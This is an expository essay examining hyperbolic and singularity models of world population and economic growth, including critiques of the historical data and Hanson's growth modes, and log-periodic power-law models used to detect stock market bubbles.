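They interpreted the peak in growth as the expected rounding-off. The peak came about 80 years before the critical time, a gap they describe as roughly 4% of the period they studied. Measuring in calendar time again makes this gap seem small. Their simple power law implies growth of about 2.5% a year in 2001, which is higher than the rate they report for any year. Actual growth had averaged 1.5% over the previous decade or so. The same curve implies that population would roughly double between 1999 and 2024, but it increased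 by 37%.

A similar fit can produce an even later date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post with an interactive version of the 1960 model, suggests setting t₀ near 2100 and k at 1.17, which gives "a reasonably nice fit". The fit was judged by eye, but these settings move the singularity more than 70 years later without changing the equation.

Sornette compared the hyperbola with an exponential again in *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2014), which found that population grew superexponentially until the mid-1960s. Growth then slowed, and in the last decade of their data it was close to exponential, averaging 1.0% a year. They also applied the comparison to atmospheric carbon dioxide, which kept accelerating until about 1990 and then began to decelerate.

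These results weaken the case for a singularity in the 2050s. In 2001 Johansen and Sornette cited the agreement between the critical times for population and economic series as support for that date. Hüsler and Sornette's model also links population to the economy, with carbon dioxide emissions as a proxy for capital and technology, but the two series they examined stopped accelerating about 25 years apart. A fit to the whole record since the year 0 averages over the change in the 1960s, so it could still give a singularity in 2052 after population had stopped accelerating.

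### The demographic transition

The acceleration ended because of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Population grows fastest between the two declines. Golosovsky attributes slower growth in developed countries to falling birth rates, and notes that fertility is lower where women have more education. IBTimes UK also cites contraception, women's employment, urbanisation and changing family choices.

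Kremer's feedback depends on higher income leading to more births, and the transition broke that link. As countries became richer, parents had fewer children, so additional output raised living standards instead of population. Larger populations could still produce more inventions, but this no longer led to further population growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the cancellation of a singularity and suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers.

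Birth rates fell about as far as von Foerster and colleagues had proposed. Today's global rate is slightly less than half that of 1960, according to SciTechDaily. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer. Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned in their 1960 paper that a population stays constant when its birth rate equals one divided by the average lifespan, so the birth rate needed to stop growth falls as people live longer.

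Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina built the transition into a growth model, which Golosovsky summarises. S is output per person above subsistence and l is the literate share of the population:

dN/dt = r·N·S·(1 − l)

dS/dt = γ·N·S

dl/dt = a·S·l·(1 − l)

While l is small, population and surplus speed up each other's growth, and if l stayed at zero, both would become infinite at a finite date. But a growing surplus also spreads literacy. As l approaches 1, the term in brackets approaches zero and population stops growing. With N constant, the surplus grows exponentially at rate γ·N. Literacy therefore acts as a damping term that prevents the singularity.

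The model reproduces the rise and fall in population growth, but its growth in the surplus never declines. Golosovsky shows that actual growth in the surplus peaked at about 4% a year, in the same decade as population growth. He suggests that the world went through something like a phase transition between 1960 and 1970, and points out that European integration began at the same time. That coincidence is weak evidence, since many things changed in the 1960s.

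The physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed a simpler repair in 1996. With k equal to 1, the 1960 formula makes population increase by C/(t_c − t)² people a year, where C is a constant. Kapitza added the square of a fixed time τ to the denominator:

dN/dt = C / ((t_c − t)² + τ²)

Kapitza took τ to be about 45 years, which he regarded as a generation's lifespan. The extra term prevents the denominator from reaching zero near t_c, and is negligible far from t_c, where the curve is almost a hyperbola. With C at its 1960 value of 1.8 × 10¹¹, population never increases by more than 89 million a year and levels off at about 12.6 billion. Kapitza chose the correction three decades after growth had peaked, so its agreement with the slowdown is not a successful forecast. The United Nations projection quoted by IBTimes UK has population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declining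 slightly, whereas Kapitza's curve can never decline.

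## One accelerating process or several eras of steady growth

Historians usually divide the long run into a few eras, separated by the rise of farming and the industrial revolution. Fitting a hyperbola means treating the whole period as one accelerating process. In Alexander's version, the world economy's doubling time falls along a nearly straight line that points to the early 21st century. But the same data may instead reflect a few periods of steady exponential growth, each faster than the last, or a single break around 1800 with nothing systematic before it. These readings imply different forecasts. A continuous hyperbola has a critical time, a series of eras implies steady growth until some unknown jump, and a single break gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

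### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, turned the eras into a formal model. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes world product Y as a sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = Σ cᵢ·2^(t/dᵢ)

Each term is a "growth mode" with its own initial size cᵢ and doubling time dᵢ. A fast mode that starts small barely affects the total for a long time. Once it becomes the largest term, the whole economy grows at its rate.

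Hanson fitted a sum of exponentials to 54 estimates covering two million years, most of them assembled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. He needed four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The 58-year term matches no recognised era, and Hanson thought it appeared only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

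He therefore tried another way of combining two modes x and y, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. In general, the combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so a high a makes the transition sudden and a low a makes it gradual. Three modes were now enough:

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Becomes dominant | Doublings of output | Power a at the transition |
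|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | AD 2020 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

With these values, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of its own doublings. Industry's takes about 430 years, or nearly 70 of its doublings. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Industry's 6.3-year doubling time is an extrapolation, since the transition to industry is only half complete in 2020 and the world economy has never grown that fast.

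Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. Dividing 6.3 years by factors of roughly 150 to 240 gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of his final version, from December 2000, gives a doubling time of days. The date when the next mode will begin is much less certain. If industry lasts as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting each mode's doublings separately from the rest of the economy changes the dates to 2067 and 2075.

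These forecasts rest on two economic transitions and a comparison with the growth of animal brains, which is not a form of output. Hanson also refitted his models to data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the CES version predicted 22-fold because it put the industrial transition in 2060. The result is encouraging for the plain sum, although Hanson had chosen the form of both models after seeing the whole series. The refit tests how well the sum extrapolates growth modes already under way, but not whether a new one will appear.

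### How a few eras can look like a hyperbola

Suppose an economy grows at a constant rate within each of three eras, increasing tenfold in the first 10,000 years, tenfold again in the next 1,000, and tenfold again in the next 100. Yet if it is observed only at the start and end of each era, the hyperbola 11,111/(11,111 − t) passes through all four observations, apart from rounding.

| Year | Three exponential eras | Hyperbola |
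|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,500 | 32 | 18 |
| 11,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 11,050 | 316 | 182 |
| 11,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 11,110 | 1,259 | 10,000 |

An observation halfway through an era would distinguish the curves only if its error were well below the factor of 1.7 between them. Estimates of world population in the year 0 differ by about that much. The curves diverge enormously within ten years after the last observation, when the forecast matters most.

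Hanson's results have the same structure. In his CES version, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and then the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled another 7.6 times during the farming era, and then the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. A hyperbola drawn through these steps has a scale effect B equal to the ratio of growth-rate doublings to output doublings, which is about 0.9 here. Sparse data from his eras would therefore look like a hyperbola with B close to 1.

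### Garfinkel's critique of the ancient data

On the single-break reading, the decisive change came in recent history. DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*, divides the period since 1750 into a British industrial revolution that opened up the possibilities and a twentieth century that set the pattern for later growth. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concludes that we mostly cannot use the earlier record to tell such a break from a long-running hyperbola, because the estimates are too unreliable.

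Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. His main source was Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. Angus Maddison, whose figures many economists use, also drew heavily on the *Atlas* for dates before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Agreement between the two datasets is therefore only weak evidence that either is accurate.

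Early output figures add little evidence independent of the population figures. DeLong, writing on the website Equitable Growth, inferred income before 1820 from population growth, using a modern correlation in which population growth one percentage point higher goes with $1,165 more income per person. Any acceleration in early population therefore carries over into his output series. His estimates of income per person in 1500 range from $115 to $512, depending on a rough correction for the quality of goods. The lower estimate implies that income has grown 45-fold since then, and the higher one implies 10-fold growth.

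Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, reprints most of Kremer's population figures. Averaging them over long periods shows how little acceleration they contain before 1500:

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Population at end (millions) | Average growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 5 | 0.004 |
| 5000 BC–year 0 | 5 | 170 | 0.071 |
| 0–1500 | 170 | 425 | 0.061 |
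| 1500–1900 | 425 | 1,625 | 0.34 |
| 1900–1990 | 1,625 | 5,333 | 1.32 |

Population rose from 5 to 170 million in the 5,000 years before the year 0 and from 170 to 425 million in the 1,500 years after, so its average percentage growth rate fell slightly. On a hyperbola with B = 1, the average rate would be about 14 times as high over the second population range as over the first. With B = 0.5, it would be more than three times as high.

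Garfinkel regressed the growth rate on a power of population, using data from 10,000 BC onward and adding one observation at a time. The exponent was not significantly above zero until about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he weighted each observation by the length of its period, the exponent was significantly positive for most of the record. That result depended mainly on the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC and disappeared when he removed that observation.

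Including the modern take-off produces a positive exponent, but so would a single step up in the growth rate. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow at all before 1700 and grows at a steady 2% afterwards. A regression over the whole period finds a positive exponent even though the growth rate never responds to size. The same error is possible with AI data, where capability growth jumped with the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

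The table is no stronger as evidence against a hyperbola, because it relies on the same doubtful figures. If the population in the year 0 was 100 million instead of 170 million, growth rose from 0.06% before that date to 0.10% after it. If the population was 300 million, growth fell from 0.08% to 0.02%.

Garfinkel leans towards theories in which growth changed character around the industrial revolution. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Joel Mokyr gives more weight to the growth of useful knowledge. In another group of theories, two-sector models, industry overtakes agriculture once technology is advanced enough. Kremer's theory explains the take-off mainly by population. Garfinkel objects that China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and similar technology, yet made negligible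 technical progress while Britain industrialised. He also thinks Kremer overstates the role of invention in earlier growth, much of which came from new crops, cleared land and larger markets.

These points weaken the case for a smooth hyperbola, but they don't establish Hanson's steady eras either. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is irregular growth beneath a rough ceiling. He also doesn't rule out another acceleration, and writes that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50% on a simple outside view.

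### Replies from defenders of the hyperbola

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data in a comment on Garfinkel's post but drew a different conclusion. He argued that three exponentials have more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, so a better fit from them is weaker evidence. He gave roughly equal weight to the evidence from before 10,000 BC, from 10,000 BC to 1500, and since 1500. If the middle period is discarded, he argued, there is still the long-run acceleration and the better-measured acceleration since 1500, which three exponentials fit badly.

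Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500. Maize and potatoes from the Americas raised population in the same period, which may have been a one-off event. The modern data therefore show acceleration but do not establish that it continues an ancient trend.

The two also disagreed about archaeological evidence. Researchers have estimated regional populations by counting the radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, and many of the resulting curves show a short surge followed by a plateau or decline. Researchers usually attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming, at a different date in each region. Christiano had simulated random but continuous growth and found that two spliced curves often fitted the results well, even though no break had occurred. He suspects that researchers may infer the date of intensive farming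 from the surge itself. He finds a break more plausible for the change from hunting to farming, because food production can suddenly matter once it yields more than hunting and gathering.

In a reply to Garfinkel's post, Roodman pointed out that a singularity needs only a positive B, not B = 1. This is a strong point against Garfinkel's regressions, because their interval for B includes 0.4. Roodman added that a model without stated assumptions about its errors cannot fail a test, because the errors can account for any discrepancy. Kremer did check whether his errors were independent, which Garfinkel overlooks in the example of a single step.

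Roodman also sees a theoretical gap in Hanson's model. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that every later growth mode was already growing at a tiny scale two million years ago. If each new mode is a hundred times faster than the last, another could follow within days, with output doubling in seconds, so an endless sequence of eras again leads to a singularity. Hanson expected physical limits to take effect within a few decades. Roodman allowed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, partly because output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with the predictions of his own diffusion model, fitted to data up to 1700.

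The economic historian Anton Howes described a mechanism that could produce either pattern. Each invention gives large gains at first and smaller ones as it spreads, until everyone who can use it has it. Total growth depends on how closely these bursts follow one another and on the size of the sectors they affect. Even a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would have added little to total growth, because the economy was mostly agricultural. Smooth total growth can therefore hide abrupt changes within sectors, and a sudden rise in total growth may come from a sector that had long been growing quickly. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, still considers the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

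### Nielsen's separate hyperbolas

Ron Nielsen rejects both eras of steady growth and a sudden take-off. In *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017), he argues that the historical data are obviously simple once replotted. He plots the reciprocal of population and finds three straight lines, separated by transitions, for 10,000–500 BC, AD 500–1200 and AD 1400–1950. Each line represents hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

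The scheme is flexible because each line needs a slope and a starting level, and Nielsen also chooses where it begins and ends. Data that don't fit a line can therefore be treated as part of a transition. The two transitions before 1950 together last 1,200 years, longer than either of the later episodes.

Kremer's figures do not support the first episode of hyperbolic growth, from 10,000 to 500 BC. The reciprocal of population should fall at a constant rate over that period, but the rate varies about sevenfold. A reciprocal plot also squeezes large populations together near zero, so recent changes in growth are hard to see.

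Even if the episodes were real, they would be a poor basis for forecasting a singularity. A hyperbola through Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and 500 BC becomes infinite around 100 BC. Population instead left that path and grew more slowly, and according to Nielsen, this has happened three times.

### Why growth might accelerate and then become steady

Economic theory offers a reason for growth to accelerate for millennia and then stop accelerating. Charles Jones's model, like Kremer's, begins with ideas that everyone can use at once, which economists call non-rival. Output Y depends on the stock of ideas A, labour L and a fixed amount of land T:

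Y = A^σ · L^β · T^(1−β)

New ideas come from the number of people looking for them, L_A:

ΔA = δ · L_A^λ · A^φ

A λ below 1 allows for several people discovering the same thing, and φ measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones.

Suppose first that population growth keeps income at subsistence, as Kremer assumed, and that a constant share of people look for ideas. Population N is then proportional to A^(σ/(1−β)). Substituting this into the equation for ideas makes population's growth rate approximately proportional to N^B, with

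B = λ − (1 − φ)(1 − β)/σ

With the values in Jones's main simulation (λ = 3/4, φ = 1/2, β = 2/3 and σ = 1), B is 0.58, which gives hyperbolic growth.

Now suppose that population no longer responds to income and grows at a constant rate n. Growth in ideas settles at λn/(1 − φ), or 1.5n. After allowing for the fixed supply of land, income per person grows at about 1.17n, or about 1.2% a year if n is 1%. The two cases have the same equations for output and ideas and differ only in the response of births to income, which the demographic transition ended.

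In Jones's full model, people choose how many children to have. When they are very poor, higher wages lead to more births, but later the time that children take becomes too costly and births decline. Oded Galor and David Weil's model produces a similar transition through a different mechanism, which Jones summarises as parents trading quantity of children for quality. In both models, growth accelerates without an outside shock.

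Jones assumes that population growth eventually falls to zero, in which case growth in income per person also gradually stops. In his simulation, population growth peaks in 2025, about six decades later than it did in reality, so the model explains the pattern better than the dates.

The model also combines gradual feedback with sudden change. Jones attributes much of the modern acceleration to better property rights, which let inventors keep more of the value of their inventions. Between 25,000 BC and the 20th century, the simulated flow of new ideas rises 110,000-fold. Larger population accounts for a factor of 108, existing knowledge for a factor of 4, and property rights for a factor of 245. Without the 20th-century improvement in property rights, the simulated industrial revolution comes more than 300 years later. Jones chose these property-rights shocks to make the simulation match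 the population record exactly, using about as many parameters as observations. The match is therefore not evidence for the factor of 245.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Reliable population estimates from the middle of the farming era would provide the most direct historical test. Between 5000 BC and AD 1500, the growth rate should rise several-fold if growth was hyperbolic, stay roughly constant in Hanson's model, and follow no particular trend if the important break came later. The test requires population figures for dates such as the year 0 with errors well below a factor of 1.5.

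Regional records would help because world totals combine places in different eras. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* points out that almost everyone else was still foraging when the people of Abu Hureyra, an early settlement in Syria, began growing cereals. A series of abrupt local changes can therefore look gradual in the world total. Sharp local accelerations that followed independently dated changes in farming would favour distinct eras. Growth that rose steadily within regions, and faster in the larger ones, would instead favour Kremer's feedback. Christiano considers China's population series the only regional record likely to be informative on its own.

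Modern output is much better measured, and both extrapolations have predicted it poorly. A comment in the archived discussion *Hyperbolic growth* puts world economic growth at about 6% in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings of output later. With B at 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate from GWP, a hyperbola implies that growth should have roughly tripled over those doublings, to about 19%. In Hanson's CES model, growth rises from about 5% a year in 2000 to 5.6% in the early 2020s, and eventually to 11%. The slowdown is easier to reconcile with a single past break, or with Jones's model after births stop responding to income. It does not exclude a new era, because Hanson's next mode would barely affect total growth until shortly before it took over.

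## Fitting log-periodic curves to asset prices

Share prices are much better data for fitting these models than world population or output, because exchanges publish prices every trading day and bubbles recur. Population and output each provide only one long acceleration, known mostly from doubtful estimates. In the log-periodic power law (LPPL) model of a bubble, the log price accelerates towards a critical time t_c while oscillating ever faster. Many papers call the model LPPLS, where the final S stands for "singularity", or the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette model. The oscillating curve that Johansen and Sornette fitted to world population belongs to the same family.

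Economists usually define a bubble as a price above the asset's fundamental value. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, object that nobody knows the fundamental value precisely, and that an exponentially rising price may simply reflect an exponentially rising value. The LPPL model instead defines a bubble as a temporary period of superexponential price growth. Analysts can then diagnose a bubble from prices alone, though the reliability of the diagnosis depends on how well the model fits those prices.

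### Imitation and the chance of a crash

Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, in *Crashes as Critical Points*, begin with traders who have no real information and copy their contacts. Each trader is in one of two states, such as buying or selling. The state of trader i is

s_i = sign(K·Σs_j + σ·ε_i)

where the sum covers the traders connected to i, and ε_i is a random influence on that trader alone. K is the strength of imitation and σ the strength of the random influence. When K is small relative to σ, buyers and sellers roughly balance. As K approaches a critical value, clusters of agreement grow, until a small disturbance can tip much of the market to one side. If that side is selling, the price crashes.

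The hazard rate, h, is the probability per unit of time that a crash happens in the next instant if it has not happened yet. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate feeds on itself:

dh/dt = C·h^δ

where C is a constant and δ − 1 is the effective number of other traders who influence a typical trader. This is the hyperbolic growth equation with a scale effect B of δ − 1, so h is proportional to (t_c − t)^(−1/(δ−1)) and becomes infinite at t_c.

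The network version gives the same power law, but only with two further assumptions. Johansen and colleagues assume that K rises smoothly towards its critical value, although they say they do not know what drives it. They also assume that the hazard rate rises in the same way as the market's sensitivity to small disturbances.

### From crash risk to the price

Suppose a crash would cut the price by a fixed fraction κ. Someone who holds the asset for a short time dt then faces an expected loss of κ·h·dt. Traders accept that risk only if the price rises fast enough to make up for it, so before a crash the price must grow at the rate κ·h. The basic model leaves out dividends, interest and risk aversion, although *Critical Market Crashes*, a later review, notes that the argument can be extended to risk-averse traders.

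Adding up this growth over time gives the log price. With m written for 1 − 1/(δ − 1), the result is

ln p(t) = a + b·(t_c − t)^m

where b is negative and m lies between 0 and 1. Because m is positive, the last term vanishes at t_c and the price stays finite. Because m is below 1, the slope of the log price, which is the growth rate, becomes infinite there.

The table below shows a bubble with m = 1/3 in which the price would double from 50 to 100 over 1,000 days and a crash would cut the price by 25%.

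| Days left until t_c | Price | Growth (% a day) | Chance of a crash (% a day) | Chance of no crash so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 23 |
| 10 | 86.1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 93.3 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 8 |
| 0 | 100 | infinite | infinite | 6 |

The daily chance of a crash is highest at t_c, so Johansen and colleagues call t_c the most probable time for one. But 6% of such bubbles would reach t_c without a crash. The model needs this chance of avoiding a crash because if one were certain by t_c, traders would sell in advance and the bubble would never form.

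In this example, the chance of a crash is 77% in the first 900 days and 16% in the last 100, contrary to Johansen and colleagues' statement that a crash long before t_c is not very likely. Early crashes would be less likely if part of the price growth were an ordinary return instead of payment for crash risk. The usual fitting procedures don't address this problem because they use the shape of the curve but don't use the total crash risk it implies.

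Since the crash may come before t_c, the fitted t_c should tend to fall somewhat after the crash. Johansen and Sornette observe this in their fits in *Critical Crashes* and regard it as consistent with the theory. The model also allows bubbles to end without a crash, so a single outcome can rarely contradict it.

Whether to fit the price or its logarithm depends on the assumed size of the crash, which the model does not determine. If a crash wipes out a fraction of the whole price, the logarithm of the price follows a power law. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* explains that the price itself follows a power law if the crash wipes out only a fraction of the gain made during the bubble. An analyst who fits the price itself can mistake steady exponential growth for acceleration towards a critical time.

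A good fit would not show that rising prices cause further rises, because the hazard rate in the derivation above does not depend on the price. Filimonov and colleagues do describe bubbles as this kind of feedback, in which demand pushes up the price and the higher price attracts more demand. Johansen and colleagues also consider a version with feedback, in which the hazard rate rises faster when the price is higher. Its solution is a true hyperbola, and the price becomes infinite at t_c.

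### The oscillations and the full equation

Real traders range from individuals to pension funds, so Johansen and colleagues also built a hierarchical network. It starts with two linked traders. A diamond with two new traders at its other corners replaces the link, then smaller diamonds replace each of its four links, and so on. Most traders end up with two contacts and a few have very many. In this network the exponent of the power law can be a complex number, which adds an oscillation in the logarithm of the time left:

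ln p(t) = a + b·(t_c − t)^m + c·(t_c − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ)

This is the full LPPL equation. Its linear coefficients are in lower case here because B already stands for the scale effect.

| Parameter | Role |
|---|---|
| a | The log price at t_c |
| b | The size of the overall acceleration, negative for a rising bubble |
| c | The size of the oscillations |
| t_c | The critical time, when the bubble ends if it has not already crashed |
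| m | How strongly the rise is concentrated at the end |
| ω | How quickly the oscillations follow one another on a logarithmic time scale |
| φ | The position of the oscillations, which also depends on the unit of time |

About 46% of the rise in the log price comes in the last tenth of the bubble when m = 1/3, but only 13% when m = 0.9.

The cosine repeats whenever ω·ln(t_c − t) changes by 2π. From one oscillation to the next, the time left therefore shrinks by the factor

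λ = e^(2π/ω)

If ω is 9, the factor is about 2, so peaks 800, 400 and 200 days before t_c will be followed by peaks 100, 50 and 25 days before it. In the fits that Johansen and Sornette made to four stock market crashes, the factor was between 2.2 and 2.7. They regard the similarity of these values as a key test of the theory, although the theory does not predict a particular value.

Analysts can estimate t_c from the timing of the oscillations. The time from the last peak to t_c equals the last interval between peaks divided by λ − 1. In the example, the intervals are 400 and 200 days, so λ is 2 and the remaining time is 200 days. But the result is very sensitive to the dates of the peaks. Dating the middle peak 30 days too late changes the remaining time to 111 days, and dating it 30 days too early changes it to 378.

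Such errors are likely, because the oscillations have to be small. The growth rate compensates for crash risk, which cannot be negative, so the fitted price must never fall before t_c. This requires, to a close approximation, that

D = m·|b| / (ω·|c|) ≥ 1

where D is the damping parameter. With m = 1/3 and ω = 9, c can be at most 3.7% of b. In a bubble that doubles the price, the oscillations then start at about 2.6% above and below the trend. If prices typically move by 1% a day, random changes add up to that much in about seven trading days. A "peak" can therefore be nothing more than a good week.

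### The search for the best fit

Linear regression gives a, b and c once the other four parameters, t_c, m, ω and φ, are fixed. The squared error as a function of these four has many local minima. Early researchers used methods such as taboo search, which explores widely and avoids parameter values it has already tried. They then refined the ten best results, but had no guarantee of finding the best fit.

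Filimonov and Sornette removed much of the difficulty by splitting the cosine in two:

ln p(t) = a + (t_c − t)^m · [b + c₁·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t)) + c₂·sin(ω·ln(t_c − t))]

The new coefficients are c₁ = c·cos φ and c₂ = c·sin φ. The equation still has seven parameters, but four are now linear (a, b, c₁ and c₂) and only three are nonlinear (t_c, m and ω). The calibration then works as follows:

1. Choose a window of dates and take the logarithm of the prices.
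2. Choose a trial value of t_c after the end of the window.
3. For trial values of m and ω, find the four linear coefficients by regression.
4. Adjust m and ω by local search to reduce the squared error, from several random starting points.
5. Repeat for other values of t_c, which gives the profile over the critical time.

Filimonov and Sornette tested this on six-month windows of the Shanghai index between 1999 and 2011. They found at most three distinct minima at any t_c, and 20 local searches were enough to locate them. The method is still used, for example to study the Iranian stock market in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025).

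A reliable search finds the best-fitting LPPL curve whether or not there is a bubble. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge that any fitting procedure will produce some result, and recall John von Neumann's joke that "with four parameters I can fit an elephant". *Financial bubbles* (2014), written by proponents of the model, also warns that an apparently good fit can arise by chance.

Grobys (2023), in *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market*, warns that solving for all the parameters at once produces spurious fits that depend on the starting values. His procedure starts from a "worst-case scenario" in which t_c is the next period, a is the latest log price and b is −1, with m fixed at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. This is easy to do in a spreadsheet, but a local search that starts from an imminent singularity may settle on a nearby minimum and miss a better fit with a later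 t_c.

### Limits and filters

Because every price series produces a fit, analysts discard fits whose parameters don't look like those of a bubble. The limits on these parameters vary from paper to paper. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) allows a range of ω more than three times as wide as the one in Filimonov and colleagues' paper.

| Condition | Filimonov and colleagues | Shu and Zhu | Grobys |
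|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent m | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Frequency ω | 6 to 13 | 2 to 25 | 5 to 15 |
| Size of oscillations | D at least 0.8 | D at least 1 | c smaller than b |

Analysts limit ω because very fast oscillations fit random noise and very slow ones blend into the trend. The usual limits come from fits to past bubbles, in which ω averaged 6.35 with a standard deviation of 1.55. If those frequencies were normally distributed, about 41% would be below the lower limit of 6. Filimonov and colleagues explain that analysts often raise the lower limit because a badly fitted trend can create a slow oscillation. One of the six episodes in *Critical Crashes*, the 1985 fall of the dollar against the Swiss franc, has an ω of 5.2, so the lower limit would exclude it.

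These limits can determine the choice between two nearly equal candidates for the critical time of the 2015 Shanghai bubble, 18 June and early July. The June fit had an ω of 5.85, so a minimum of 6 would rule it out and leave July as the only forecast. Filimonov and colleagues found that ω for the June date could plausibly be from 5.47 to 6.07, so rejecting it was not justified. D was 0.83 for June and 0.80 for July, so both fits pass the relaxed minimum of 0.8, but neither would count as a bubble under the strict minimum of 1.

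Filimonov and colleagues relax the limit on D because real crashes take weeks or months, whereas the derivation assumes a single instant drop. This is a reasonable point about crashes, but when D is clearly below 1, the curve no longer follows from the model's argument because it has stretches where the price falls and the implied chance of a crash is negative.

Shu and Zhu also reject any fit whose t_c is more than a fifth of the window's length past the last observation, because predictions get worse with distance. The limit is 150 days for a window of 750 trading days and ten days for a window of 50. This rule is part of the reason every accepted fit implies that the bubble will end soon.

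Another filter counts the oscillations. Random noise can look like one slow oscillation, so *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) and Shu and Zhu both require

(ω/π)·ln[(t_c − t₁)/(t_c − t₂)] ≥ 2.5

where t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the window. The left-hand side is the number of half-oscillations, so the minimum is one and a quarter full ones. This number grows without limit as t_c approaches t₂. With a 200-day window and an ω of 2, a critical time 20 days ahead gives 1.5 half-oscillations and fails, while one only a day ahead gives 3.4 and passes. The additional oscillations are squeezed into the last few days, where there are hardly any prices to confirm them.

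Shu and Zhu then test for oscillations. They subtract the fitted trend from the log price, rescale what is left and look for a dominant frequency in ln(t_c − t) with a Lomb periodogram, a method for finding cycles in unevenly spaced data. They require that the strongest frequency be unlikely to have arisen by chance. Johansen and Sornette had used the same technique earlier but did not assign confidence levels to it because they did not know the nature of the noise. The test is also not independent of the fit, because t_c and m were chosen partly to make the oscillations regular.

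### Start dates and the confidence indicator

Nobody knows exactly when a bubble began. A long fitting window may include years of ordinary growth, and a short one may contain mostly noise. An analyst who tries many start dates and reports only the best-looking fit can find a bubble in unremarkable data.

Sornette, Demos and colleagues, in *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, introduced a confidence indicator, which is the share of windows ending on a given day whose fits pass the filters. Shu and Zhu used 141 windows for each end date, from 750 trading days down to 50 in steps of five. Repeating this for 638 end dates between 2005 and 2018 required almost 90,000 fits.

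A high value means that the bubble pattern depends little on the start date. In practice the values are low. The highest that Shu and Zhu report for rising prices is 0.27, in 2007, or about 38 of the 141 windows. They also treat peaks of 0.10 in 2009 and 0.118 in 2015 as bubble signals, although about nine-tenths of the windows failed in both cases.

The indicator is the share of windows whose fits pass the filters, not the probability of a crash. All 141 windows include the same last 50 trading days, so a short burst of prices can affect every fit, and the 17 accepted windows are far from independent confirmations. The value also depends on the filters, since wider limits can only raise it. Shu and Zhu do not set a minimum value for a signal, so the analyst has to decide which peaks count.

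The choice of end date can also introduce hindsight. In *Critical Crashes*, each fit stops at the market's highest point before the crash, which nobody could have identified at the time. Shu and Zhu avoid this by using successive end dates and only the prices before each one. *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019) varies one end of the window at a time. Its expanding windows all begin on 3 November 2014 and end on successively later dates, while its shrinking windows all end on 20 April 2015.

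### Intervals for the critical time

Shu and Zhu estimate the uncertainty in the critical time t_c by pooling its values from all accepted fits. For the 2015 bubble they collected 48 such fits, using data windows that ended between 22 April and 11 June. The middle 90% of the critical times ran from 27 May to 6 August. This range shows how much t_c varies with the window, but it leaves out the statistical error within each fit. It also mixes forecasts made up to seven weeks apart, so some of the critical times had already passed by the time the last window ended.

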